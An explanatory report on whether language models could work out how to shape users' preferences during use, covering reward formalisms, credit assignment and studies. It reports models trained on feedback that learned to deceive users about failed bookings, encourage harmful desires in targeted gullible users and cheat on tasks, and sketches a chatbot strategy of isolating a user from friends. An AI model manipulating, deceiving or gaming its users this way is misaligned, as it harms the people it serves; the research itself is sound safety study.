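# Whether AI models could work out how to shape a user's preferences at inference time, without being trained to

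## Background: preferences that an AI system can change

Preference shaping means changing what a person wants or values, rather than satisfying the wants they already have. Parents, teachers and advertisers all do it. Recommender systems (the software that picks the next video or post) and chatbots can do it too, either by design or as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as clicks or good ratings. This is a problem for AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people want, because a system whose job is to satisfy people's preferences can raise its score by changing those preferences.

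One worry is that an AI system that learns by trial and error over many interactions might discover ways to make people easier to please. Another is that a large language model might work out how to shape a particular user's preferences during a conversation, from what the user has told it, without having been trained to.

### Shaping, satisfying, persuading, manipulating

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives the example of YouTube's recommendations turning a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a single weekend. Suppose the listener mildly likes a singer on Saturday. Playing one of the singer's songs satisfies that preference. If by Sunday evening she wants interviews, concert footage and a ticket, none of which she would have cared about on Friday, the recommendations have shaped her preferences. Each recommendation may well have satisfied what she wanted at that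 moment, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the change.

Nothing in the story makes the weekend bad for her. Kanwal and Tran think that influencing preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They give the examples of moral education and public health work on smoking, in which institutions deliberately shape what people want. They also divide preferences into layers: momentary wants, goals that are means to other goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. An appetite for concert footage is close to a momentary want, so a study that finds a change in it has not yet shown that the person's values changed.

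Whether a change came about by fair means is a separate question. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these survive the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The study classes deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, as a form of manipulation. It does not class coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, or nudging, which changes how the options are laid out, as manipulation.

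Philosophers are less confident about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that writers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, and that tactics people ordinarily call manipulative may not be, depending on the details. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a book chapter from Cambridge University Press, is more pessimistic. It says that no good theory defines manipulation in terms of rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and that perhaps no definition will capture it. The word "deliberately" is also hard to apply to a language model, since it is unclear what a model does deliberately.

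Experimenters can make some progress without settling this. Akbulut and colleagues count the manipulative cues in a model's writing and call their frequency the model's propensity to manipulate. They separately measure how much people's beliefs or behaviour change, which they call efficacy. The distinction matters because, in their experiments, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

Preference shaping overlaps with all these categories but is distinct from them. A good argument about factory farming can change what someone wants to eat by entirely rational means. A salesman who lies about a car's mileage manipulates the buyer without changing what the buyer wants, which is a reliable car at a low price.

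### A model in which the person changes

Researchers usually describe decisions over time with a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the system is in some state $s$ and takes an action $a$, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function $R$ assigns the step a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over $H$ steps, where $H$ is the optimization horizon. When engineers use an MDP for alignment, the reward function represents what the person wants and does not change.

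Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that last assumption. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

As before, $S$ is the set of states of the world and $A$ is the set of actions. The new element, $\Theta$, is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. The transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, so an action can affect both. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, which scores a step as the person would score it in that cognitive state.

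The letter $\theta$ stands for everything in the person that affects the score, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. It combines them because techniques that learn a reward function from human feedback do not separate them. A person who has changed her values and a person who has merely heard a false rumour may give the same new rating. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief should generally not count as a change of reward function, but their formalism leaves that decision to whoever applies it. A change in $\theta$ therefore does not by itself show that the person's preferences have changed.

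Once the person can change, a single step may have several scores, and someone has to choose among them. Take a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request of hers for unhealthy food, and who later tells it to forget all that and order a burger. Should the assistant go by the earlier Alice or the present one? Carroll and colleagues compare eight general answers and find fault with every one. The answer that bears most directly on preference shaping is real-time reward, under which the person's current state scores each step as it happens:

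$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Maximizing a user's approval in the moment sounds harmless, even respectful. It is also close to what a recommender system does when it is trained by reinforcement learning to collect clicks, because a click records the user's approval at that moment.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In an example of what can go wrong, a man called Bob starts out in a "natural" state and dislikes conspiracy theories. At every step the system can either show him conspiracy material or do nothing. Showing him the material puts him in an "influenced" state for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to the natural one. Bob scores the system's showing him the material at −100 in his natural state and +100 in his influenced state.

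Under real-time reward, the first influence action therefore yields a reward of −100 and every later one yields +100. Doing nothing yields +10 per step, going by the numbers Carroll and colleagues print for an example they describe as mathematically identical.

| Horizon | Total if the system influences Bob at every step | Total if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
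| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

Over $H$ steps, the total reward is $100(H-2)$ with influence and $10H$ without it. Influence therefore yields more reward only when the horizon is at least three steps, and each further step widens the gap by 90. A system that maximizes real-time reward over such a horizon will accept the initial penalty for the larger rewards that follow, and will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist against the wishes he had when it started.

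Philosophers dispute whether a person's different selves can be compared, so a +100 from one Bob and a −100 from the other may not be amounts of the same thing. Defending the policy on the grounds that Bob ends up with more of what he enjoys assumes that they are. Carroll and colleagues also have an example that does not depend on anyone's feelings about conspiracy theories, and it seems to me harder to explain away than Bob's. The person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before being influenced, and at 25 and 20 afterwards, so they prefer inaction by the same margin in both states. Over two steps, doing nothing throughout earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing the person and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25. Real-time reward is higher with influence only because the influenced person gives higher marks to everything.

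In an example mathematically identical to Bob's, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She objects to the nudge while tired, but once energized she is glad of it and would want it even for times when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana. By itself, the formalism can establish that a policy changes someone, but not whether the change is objectionable.

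### What counts as influence, and as an incentive for it

People change anyway, so influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, $\pi_{noop}$, which does nothing at every step. Write $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ for the sequence of cognitive states the person passes through. A policy $\pi$ influences the person's reward function if it makes some sequences more or less likely than inaction would:

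$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{noop})$$

An objective has an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the person in this sense. For Bob, real-time reward has this incentive at horizon 3 but not at horizon 2.

The definition does not require intention. For example, an objective might reward a system only for acting at random. If random behaviour happens to change people's preferences, the objective carries an influence incentive, even though the policy was not selected for its effect on anyone. The definition is deliberately broad because side effects can also do harm, but this means that an influence incentive does not prove that a system aims to influence people.

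The baseline is the weaker part. A person who opens a news feed will see something, and one example about clickbait uses ordinary news as the default, a choice acknowledged to be somewhat arbitrary. Inaction is even harder to define for a chatbot, because silence, a refusal and a bland answer would each give a different baseline, and so a different measure of influence.

An incentive of this kind is a property of an objective and an environment together, and a given system may or may not act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms for this distinction. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learning system if the system would learn the behaviour at better than chance rates, given enough capacity and training experience, and *hidden* if the system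 would not learn it even then. The system *pursues* the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour.

Krueger and colleagues give the example of a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Some users are harder to predict than others, and driving them away would improve the score, so there is an incentive to do it. A myopic learner, which considers only the immediate step, doesn't account for how today's recommendations affect who returns tomorrow, so the incentive may stay hidden from it. Their simulations showed that changing the training method can reveal the incentive. The learner may still not act on it, perhaps because working out which recommendations drive people away is too hard, or because changing the tastes of the users who stay improves its score more.

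Hiding an incentive to change preferences does not prevent a system from changing them by accident. A system without that incentive also differs from one with an incentive to keep preferences fixed. Krueger and colleagues often prefer the first kind, since people should be able to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

Suppose training would reward some long strategy of influence, but the learner never happens to try it. The incentive still counts as revealed but unpursued, because the learner would have tried the strategy with unlimited experience. An observer would find it hard to tell this case from a hidden incentive. Longer training will not uncover a hidden incentive, but a better search method may be enough for the learner to find a strategy it has not yet tried.

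### Weights and context

A language model can get better at searching without more training, because what it writes depends on its context as well as its weights. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The context is all the text the model conditions on when it answers: its instructions, the conversation so far, any documents or notes the software has retrieved, and its own written reasoning. A model with weights $w$ and context $c$ gives each possible reply $y$ a probability $p_w(y \mid c)$. At inference time, when people are using the model, $w$ stays fixed and only $c$ changes.

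If a user mentions early in a conversation that she has just moved to a new city and distrusts doctors, the model can use this in every later reply without any change to its weights. It loses access to the information when she closes the chat, unless the product has persistent memory, which stores notes or past conversations and adds them to the context in later sessions.

The separation is only partial, because a model's ability to use her remark comes from its weights. Training on human writing teaches a model a lot about how people come to want things. Training therefore contributes to any preference shaping the model does, and "without being trained to" can only mean that training did not reward that particular strategy.

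Sycophancy, the known tendency of chatbots to tell users what they would like to hear, is already a modest example of influence that uses context in this way. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a model trained on people's ratings of its replies may implicitly infer something about the user's cognitive state and tailor its answer to win approval, even though it was trained to optimize only one step ahead. This involves no plan to change the user, but it suggests that a short training horizon doesn't strictly limit how much a model can infer from a conversation.

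The word "horizon" has two easily confused meanings. It can be the length of the episodes over which training adds up rewards, or the planning depth, which is how many steps ahead a system looks when it chooses an action. Carroll and colleagues show that the two can lead to different behaviour in the same environment. A language model trained on short exchanges could still, in use, write out a plan that covers a month of conversations.

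A model's plan to shape a user's preferences would matter only if it served some aim the model had, worked on actual people, and changed them lastingly. But the model would first have to find such a plan. If an influence incentive is present but training does not produce a strategy that exploits it, could the model find one while in use?

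## Why trial-and-error training has difficulty finding long influence strategies

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned reward. It can miss a high-reward influence strategy in two ways. The model may never try the strategy, which leaves nothing to reinforce (a failure of exploration). Or the model may try it and earn the reward, but the training algorithm may be unable to identify which replies earned it (a failure of credit assignment). Both failures become more likely as the strategy gets longer.

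### Why a model may never try the strategy

A developer might reward a companion chatbot for the time a user spends with it. The chatbot could increase that time by making the user prefer its company to that of her friends. Over a long conversation, it might ask about her friends, take her side in a quarrel, return to the quarrel later, question whether her friends understand her, and finally suggest that it understands her. A supportive chatbot could make any one of these moves by chance, but suppose the strategy works only if the chatbot makes all five in that order.

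Let $p$ be the probability that the chatbot makes the next move when the moment comes, given that it has made the earlier ones. If the strategy has $k$ moves, the probability of the whole is

$$P(\text{whole strategy}) = p^k$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $k = 5$, that is one conversation in 100,000, and with ten moves it is one in ten billion. A service with a million such conversations a day would produce the five-move strategy by chance about ten times a day, but a training run that samples a few thousand conversations would probably never produce it.

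The formula assumes that one failed move ruins the whole strategy, which is often too strict. If the chatbot can retry a failed move on the next turn, it only needs five successes during the conversation. At the same $p$, the chance of this is 0.16% in 10 turns, 4.3% in 20 turns and 57% in 50 turns. So a long strategy need not be rare in a long conversation, provided that failed attempts do no damage. But failed attempts often do damage with people, since a user who notices that a chatbot is speaking badly of her friends may become harder to influence.

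Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, measured a gap much like the one between $p$ and $p^k$, although their models worked on computer tasks and had no human users. They calculated how probable a reinforcement-trained model's behaviour would have been for the base model, the same model before that training. Single actions were only a little unusual, with an average negative log-likelihood under the base model (a score that rises as an action becomes less probable) of 12.20, against 10.25 for the base model's own actions. For whole successful runs, however, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities under the trained and base models reached about 228, which makes them roughly $10^{99}$ times as probable after training.

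That figure greatly exaggerates how rare the underlying strategies were, because it depends on the exact wording of every reply and piece of reasoning, and the same strategy can be worded in countless ways. Still, the base model would hardly ever have produced the whole sequence of steps, even though each step was fairly likely on its own.

### Why a late reward teaches so little about an early move

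Suppose the chatbot does get through all five moves, and the user stays for hours. The training algorithm now has to change the weights. A standard family of methods, called policy gradient methods, changes them in this direction:

$$\nabla_w J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_w \log p_w(y_t \mid c_t)\,(R - b)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $T$ is the number of turns, and $R$ is the reward for the whole conversation. The baseline $b$ is usually roughly the average reward. The term $\nabla_w \log p_w(y_t \mid c_t)$ is the change in the weights that would make reply $y_t$ more likely in context $c_t$. The update multiplies this term by the same number, $R - b$, at every turn. If a conversation goes better than average, the update makes all its replies more likely, including the irrelevant and bad ones.

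Over enough conversations the irrelevant replies cancel out, because they turn up as often in bad conversations as in good ones. A rough calculation gives an idea of how many conversations are enough. Suppose one early move raises the final reward by $\delta$, and each of the other $T-1$ turns adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Compare $n$ conversations that contain the move with $n$ that do not. The difference between their average rewards has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2(T-1)/n}$. For $\delta$ to be at least twice as large as that error, the comparison needs

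$$n \geq \frac{8(T-1)\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

If the move's effect $\delta$ equals $\sigma$, a two-turn conversation needs 8 examples of each kind, and a 51-turn conversation needs 400. If the model makes the move in only a tenth of its conversations, it needs about 4,000 conversations to collect those 400. Halving the effect quadruples all these numbers. So although long conversations give a chatbot room to retry its moves, they also make it harder to learn from the result.

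$\delta$ shrinks when a strategy is rewarded only once it is complete. If completing all five moves earns a bonus $\Delta$, the first move adds only $p^4\Delta$ on average, or a ten-thousandth of the bonus, because the other four moves seldom follow it. By the formula above, an effect ten thousand times smaller requires a hundred million times as many conversations. A single conversation that happened to earn an enormous bonus would stand out sooner, but the update would also reinforce everything else in that conversation.

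If the user rates every reply, the algorithm can remove the noise from earlier turns by crediting each reply only with the ratings that came after it. But when influence is slow, most of the noise comes from the turns between a reply and its effect on the ratings, and this method doesn't remove that noise.

Engineers who train tool-using agents face the same difficulty. In *Self-Credit* (2026), for example, a model acts over many turns but gets a single reward of 0 or 1 for the whole attempt. According to *TRACE* (2026), such rewards work well for short reasoning problems but become sparse and noisy once an attempt runs to tens or hundreds of tool calls. A failed attempt may also contain many useful actions, and training on the outcome alone penalizes them as heavily as the mistake that caused the failure. Likewise, a chatbot that took four effective steps toward influencing a user and then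 made a mistake would learn to avoid all five actions.

### How far ahead the objective looks

In the cases discussed so far, the influence strategy was worth learning, but that depends on the optimization horizon. Some earlier writers recommended short horizons to avoid influence, while others described systems that had an incentive to influence people within a single step. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon, all of which appear in one of their worked examples.

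In the example, doing nothing earns 1 per step. A system that tries to influence the person loses 10 on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. The person's cognitive state cannot change until after the first step.

| Horizon | Total with influence | Total with inaction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 24 | 10 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

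A system cannot carry out a strategy of $N$ steps during training if its horizon is shorter than $N$, so influence, which takes at least two steps, is impossible at a horizon of one. At horizons of two to five steps, influence is possible but scores lower on the objective than inaction. At six to fifteen steps, influence scores higher. From sixteen steps on, the objective includes enough of the later decline that inaction scores higher again.

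In that example, the benefit of influence runs out. Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem about cases where it lasts. The theorem covers simple, deterministic DR-MDPs with two cognitive states, where the system cannot reverse a change in the person. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after changing the person than it ever could without changing them, real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. As with Bob, the initial loss of reward is fixed and the advantage grows with every further step.

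The theorem does not specify how long "long enough" is, and it concerns only the best policy, which a learner may never reach. It also assumes that the change is irreversible, which excludes many ordinary cases, including Bob's.

Short horizons can also cause problems. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that can offer a user either clickbait or ordinary news. Clickbait scores higher at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, and her later scores drop. A recommender with a one-step horizon cannot take that drop into account, so it offers clickbait to anyone who is not yet disillusioned, while one with a longer horizon offers news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But the same change may create an incentive to get users addicted, since addiction takes time to establish and raises scores later. Carroll and colleagues consider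 it an open empirical question whether real recommenders discover strategies of that kind.

A longer training horizon can increase the reward for slow influence, but it can also make that influence harder to learn, because it adds turns and noise and makes complete strategies rarer during exploration. If a developer lengthens the horizon and sees no manipulation, the model may have an incentive to manipulate but not yet have learned how.

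### What models have learned in one or two turns

Both difficulties are small when the horizon is very short. With one move and one turn, $p^k$ is just $p$, and no other turns add noise. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this case. Its main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is small and two years old, so the result is dated but still instructive.

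Williams and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a model on separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. In each round, the model held a batch of conversations with simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers labeled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs down, trained the model on these labels, and repeated the process. Every reply in a selected conversation got the same label, regardless of how much it contributed to the rating. This crude credit assignment matters little in conversations of one or two turns.

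| Environment | Turns | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Support for a harmful desire, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the desire |
| Booking assistance | 2 | A booking that seems to have gone through | To lie about failed bookings, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Action advice | 2 | A good experience after doing something risky | To leave out the risks |
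| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The model had already had safety training and behaved almost entirely well at first, apart from some of its advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because their method explores only through random variation in the model's replies. They suggest that KTO is good at picking up small differences between ordinary replies that lead to higher ratings. If so, the model could become harmful gradually, without first producing an outrageous reply by chance. For example, a slightly more indulgent answer to a gambler would get a slightly better rating, and the next round would start from there.

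The model also learned whom to manipulate. In one version of the therapy environment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The model's notes described these users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. After training, the model encouraged the first group's harmful wishes and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It learned to tell the groups apart faster when the only difference in their descriptions was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue.

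In a harder version, half the users were exploitable and both kinds of user sent identical opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Its targeting was far from perfect, but it needed very little conversation to distinguish the users this well.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change in the manipulative models. When Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before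 answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They also found harmful behaviour in trained Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The study is seriously limited as evidence about preference shaping, though, because the model exploited what users were already disposed to reward. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming, and they reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in preferences or values. The action-advice environment comes closest to slow influence, because the model's reply affects what the user does and that affects a later rating, but even there the delay is short. All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated behaviour was unrealistic.

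The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps in exploratory runs, but training was unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with horizons of one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. The result fits the earlier account of exploration and credit, but it would also fit a badly tuned training run, so it is little evidence about whether long strategies are hard to learn in general. The experiments are good evidence that models easily learn to influence users over short horizons when users reward it, but they leave influence over long horizons largely untested.

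### What might lower the barrier

Rewards along the way would be the most obvious help. If the user gave a higher rating after each of the chatbot's five moves, the model could learn them one at a time. It would find each new move by chance after about ten tries, so the whole strategy would take about 50 tries instead of 100,000, assuming the model kept each move as soon as it was rewarded.

Rewards at every turn make a long influence strategy easier to find mainly when the user likes every step. Flattery meets this condition, and so does gradually becoming someone's favourite confidant. If a strategy starts with something unwelcome, low early ratings would train the model out of it, as Bob's first score of −100 would. This limit is not very reassuring, because users are least likely to resist pleasant influence.

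In research on tool-using agents, intermediate rewards have helped in some cases but not others. In FrozenLake, a small grid game where an agent must avoid holes in the ice, Zhu and colleagues could calculate exactly how good each move was. Rewarding moves accordingly made the model's performance much steadier, especially when it had few turns. On a function-calling benchmark, where no such calculation was available, two methods that try to give finer-grained credit did about as well as training on the outcome alone. The method in *TRACE* sped up learning on complex search tasks by measuring how much more probable the correct answer became after each tool call, which requires having the correct answer in advance. A developer could define a "correct answer" for influence by choosing what the user should end up wanting, but would then be training the model to shape preferences on purpose.

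Better ways of dividing the reward among turns may not help much without some new source of information. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) reports that, when a program checks only the final result, spreading the reward evenly over all turns works better than using rules of thumb to concentrate it on the turns that seem important. In 98% of real runs, only one turn showed any measurable progress. Slow influence could look similar, with no visible effect for many turns until the user cancels dinner with her friends. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off between crediting whole episodes, which is coarse, and crediting single steps, which is finer but noisier. Its method mixes the two and had the highest average success rates of the methods compared on a text-based household game and a simulated web shop.

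More surprisingly, training on the final outcome alone can work quite well. Zhu and colleagues found that on tasks with many turns, their trained models stayed ahead of the base model as the number of attempts grew, across coding, database queries, function calls and FrozenLake. Earlier work on single-turn problems had suggested that the base model catches up if it gets enough attempts, because reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do.

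The trained models improved by learning to recover from mistakes rather than by making better individual moves. Given the same situation, the trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of cases in the coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake. Right after a deliberately inserted mistake, however, it chose the better action about two times in three, and it then completed 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model. Its advantage shrank when it had few turns, and on some tasks disappeared or reversed.

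The estimate $p^k$ overstates the difficulty when a model can recover from mistakes. A chatbot that had learned to smooth over a clumsy remark would not need to get five moves right the first time. But mistakes are easier to recover from in tasks such as programming than in conversations with people. A program that fails its tests can be corrected and run again, while a person may become suspicious after a mistake.

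Simulated users also don't have to remember a model's failed attempts, since each new conversation can start afresh. They can rate every turn and supply hundreds of thousands of conversations, which would deal with much of the exploration problem. But it is hard to make them realistic. Even for the two-turn conversations in the action-advice environment, Williams and colleagues had to use a different model to play the user because the first was not convincing enough. To train a model in slow preference shaping, a simulator would have to reproduce how a person's wants shift over weeks. If it got this wrong, the model would learn strategies that work on the simulator but fail on people.

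A different approach is to have a language model work out which actions deserve the credit. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) does this by having a model look back over an attempt. For each situation in the attempt, the model reads what happened next and writes a piece of advice, $f$, about what to do there. The researchers add the advice to the context and see how it changes the probability of each available action $a$. Up to a correction that keeps the probabilities adding to one, the credit for an action is

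$$\text{credit}(a) \propto \log \frac{p_w(a \mid c, f)}{p_w(a \mid c)}$$

In a toy world where an agent has to fetch a key before opening a door, about 10 sampled attempts gave estimates as accurate as those a conventional method produced from about 1,000. In a set of grid-world tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with this kind of credit needed roughly a tenth as many steps as a similar-sized model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. In one of the tasks, training still worked when only 70% of the advice was correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

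The method needs fewer attempts because the model can draw on what it already knows, for example to suspect that the key had something to do with the door. Language models have presumably also learned a good deal about why people warm to someone or fall out with their friends, and they could apply it to a transcript of a conversation in the same way. But nobody can look up the right answer there, and a model's explanation of why a user changed her mind could be plausible but wrong. The method also relies on a short list of possible actions, whereas a chatbot's possible replies are practically unlimited. The researchers suggest sampling actions instead of listing them, but leave that for future work.

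## The argument that a model in use can get round this difficulty

Nobody needs a thousand conversations with a colleague to guess that praising her project will make her keener on it. Knowing people in general, and her in particular, is usually enough. A language model might be able to do the same while in use, with its weights fixed. Spelled out, the argument for this has five premises:

1. The model already carries knowledge of how people are influenced, which it learned from human writing.
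2. It can learn from its context what this particular user is like.
3. It can turn both into a course of action with several steps, either by reasoning it out beforehand or by trying things within the context and adjusting.
4. It has an aim that a change in the user's preferences would serve.
5. It can keep acting for long enough that the change takes hold.

Premises 1 to 3 concern whether the model can find a strategy. It could find one without wanting to use it, so premise 4 supplies the motive. Premise 5 assumes that the strategy works on people and adds that its effects last.

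### What planning saves

Bob, the man whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist, makes a convenient test because his case is so small. His scores, filled in as before from the personal-trainer example, fit in one table:

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy material |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

A planner that has this table, and knows how each action changes Bob, can work backwards from the end. Let $V_h$ be the best total it can get with $h$ steps left. For a natural Bob,

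$$V_h(\text{natural}) = \max\{\,10 + V_{h-1}(\text{natural}),\; -100 + V_{h-1}(\text{influenced})\,\}$$

With one step left, the planner can get at most 10 from a natural Bob and 100 from an influenced one. With two steps left, it can get at most 20 and 200. With three steps left, doing nothing to a natural Bob gives 10 + 20 = 30, while influencing him gives −100 + 200 = 100. The planner has worked out by simple addition, without talking to Bob, that influencing him gives a higher total when three or more steps are left.

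By contrast, if a system learns by trial and error and starts out showing the material at random one time in ten, its total over three steps averages about −189 when it opens with the material and about 0 when it opens by doing nothing. Opening with the material scores so badly because the system usually does nothing next, which an influenced Bob hates. Early training would therefore push the system away from the best strategy. It might still find that strategy, because it could meanwhile learn what an influenced Bob likes, and such a small problem has few strategies to search. With a real person and fifty turns, the search would be much harder.

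The planner avoids the exploration problem because it can consider a sequence of actions without performing it. It avoids the credit problem because the table already specifies which action leads to which score.

A model in use can also plan further ahead than its training episodes lasted. One trained on exchanges of one or two turns could still do this calculation for thirty steps. Carroll and colleagues analyze a system that makes a new plan at every step, always looking a fixed number of steps ahead. In the personal-trainer example, a system that looks one or two steps ahead leaves a tired Diana alone, while one that looks further nudges her to exercise. Once she is energized, the system keeps nudging her no matter how few steps it looks ahead. By the same reasoning, a short-sighted system would not turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it would keep him one if something else had already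 made him one.

### What the planner still needs

Nobody has the table for a real person. Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that it is known, and only sketch how a developer might obtain it. The developer would learn many people's reward functions in each cognitive state and record how people move between states. This procedure relies on the assumption that different people can be in the same cognitive state and that they change in the same ways. In the argument about language models, premises 1 and 2 replace this procedure, with the model learning the general pattern from human writing and getting information about the individual from the context.

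The result could easily be wrong, and the cost of a mistake depends on how soon the planner notices it. Suppose some people who look like Bob never take to conspiracy theories, and score the material at −100 every time. Let $q$ be the planner's probability that this Bob is the persuadable kind. With three steps left, and no way to see how he is reacting, influence pays on average only if

$$100q - 300(1-q) > 30$$

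which requires $q$ to be above 82.5%. If the planner has ten steps left and can see after the first whether the material has worked, it can stop after one bad step, and $q$ need only be about 14%. So a planner that expects a long relationship, and can read the user's reactions, can act on a fairly poor guess about the user.

The planner also needs an objective, which the example specifies as maximizing Bob's approval at each moment. If it instead scored every step as a natural Bob would, it would use the same table and leave him alone, since doing nothing would earn 10 each time and showing him the material would lose 100. An accurate understanding of how to change someone is just as useful for protecting them from change. A deployed language model's ability to plan doesn't show whether it has any objective that favours changing its user.

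### Could it, would it, and would training reinforce it?

Discussions of the argument often conflate three claims: that a model could devise a strategy for influencing users if asked, that it would do so without being asked, and that training would then reinforce that strategy.

Persuasion experiments mostly test what a model can do when asked. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, for instance, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) told the persuader which of three policy proposals to get someone else to choose. Success in such an experiment is evidence that a model can persuade, but little evidence of what the same model would do with a user who only wanted help with a spreadsheet.

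*CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in conversations of several turns, provides some evidence that models manipulate users without being asked to. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was given an implicit objective of pushing the user toward some outcome, it tended to choose emotional tactics that weaken the user's autonomy and resistance. Benign guidance made those tactics rarer. But high-risk tactics became rarer under both kinds of instruction, which suggests that the model had been using some of them without any prompting. This is a reason to take spontaneous manipulation seriously, but it is much weaker evidence of spontaneous planning, because a model can habitually make users feel guilty without trying to change what they want next month.

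If the claim about training is right, the earlier difficulty would be temporary. The companion chatbot would complete its five-move strategy by chance only once in 100,000 conversations. Suppose it writes the whole strategy down in its reasoning in one conversation in 1,000, and carries it out in half of those conversations. It would then complete the strategy once in 2,000 conversations, fifty times as often. Credit assignment becomes easier too, because an update that makes the model more likely to write the plan also makes all five moves more likely.

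*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in a different setting. A small model, gpt-4o-mini, reflected on failed attempts within its context and found a way to cheat on a task that it hadn't found in 10,000 single attempts. Fine-tuning the model on these successes may also have made it more likely to cheat on other tasks. But the training runs were small, and the tasks involved things like falsifying a checklist, which can't resist or grow suspicious as a user can. For slow influence to be reinforced in the same way, the reward would also have to arrive before the training episode ended. If it did, the next model would have been trained to shape preferences, which is outside this report's question.

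### Where the argument came from

The argument comes partly from research on learned optimization rather than persuasion. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) coined the word "mesa-optimization" for when a trained model is itself an optimizer. If that can happen, training only has to produce a model that can look for strategies, and the model can then work out for itself how to influence Bob.

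*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) applied worries about manipulation to systems that act through language. One example was a system convincing a person to give it free access to the internet. That would change what the person believes or permits, but might not change what she wants. The paper noted that nobody had yet investigated how to measure or reduce manipulation in language agents specifically. It suggested that someone outside the conversation could judge the system's behaviour, since a manipulated user is a poor judge of manipulation.

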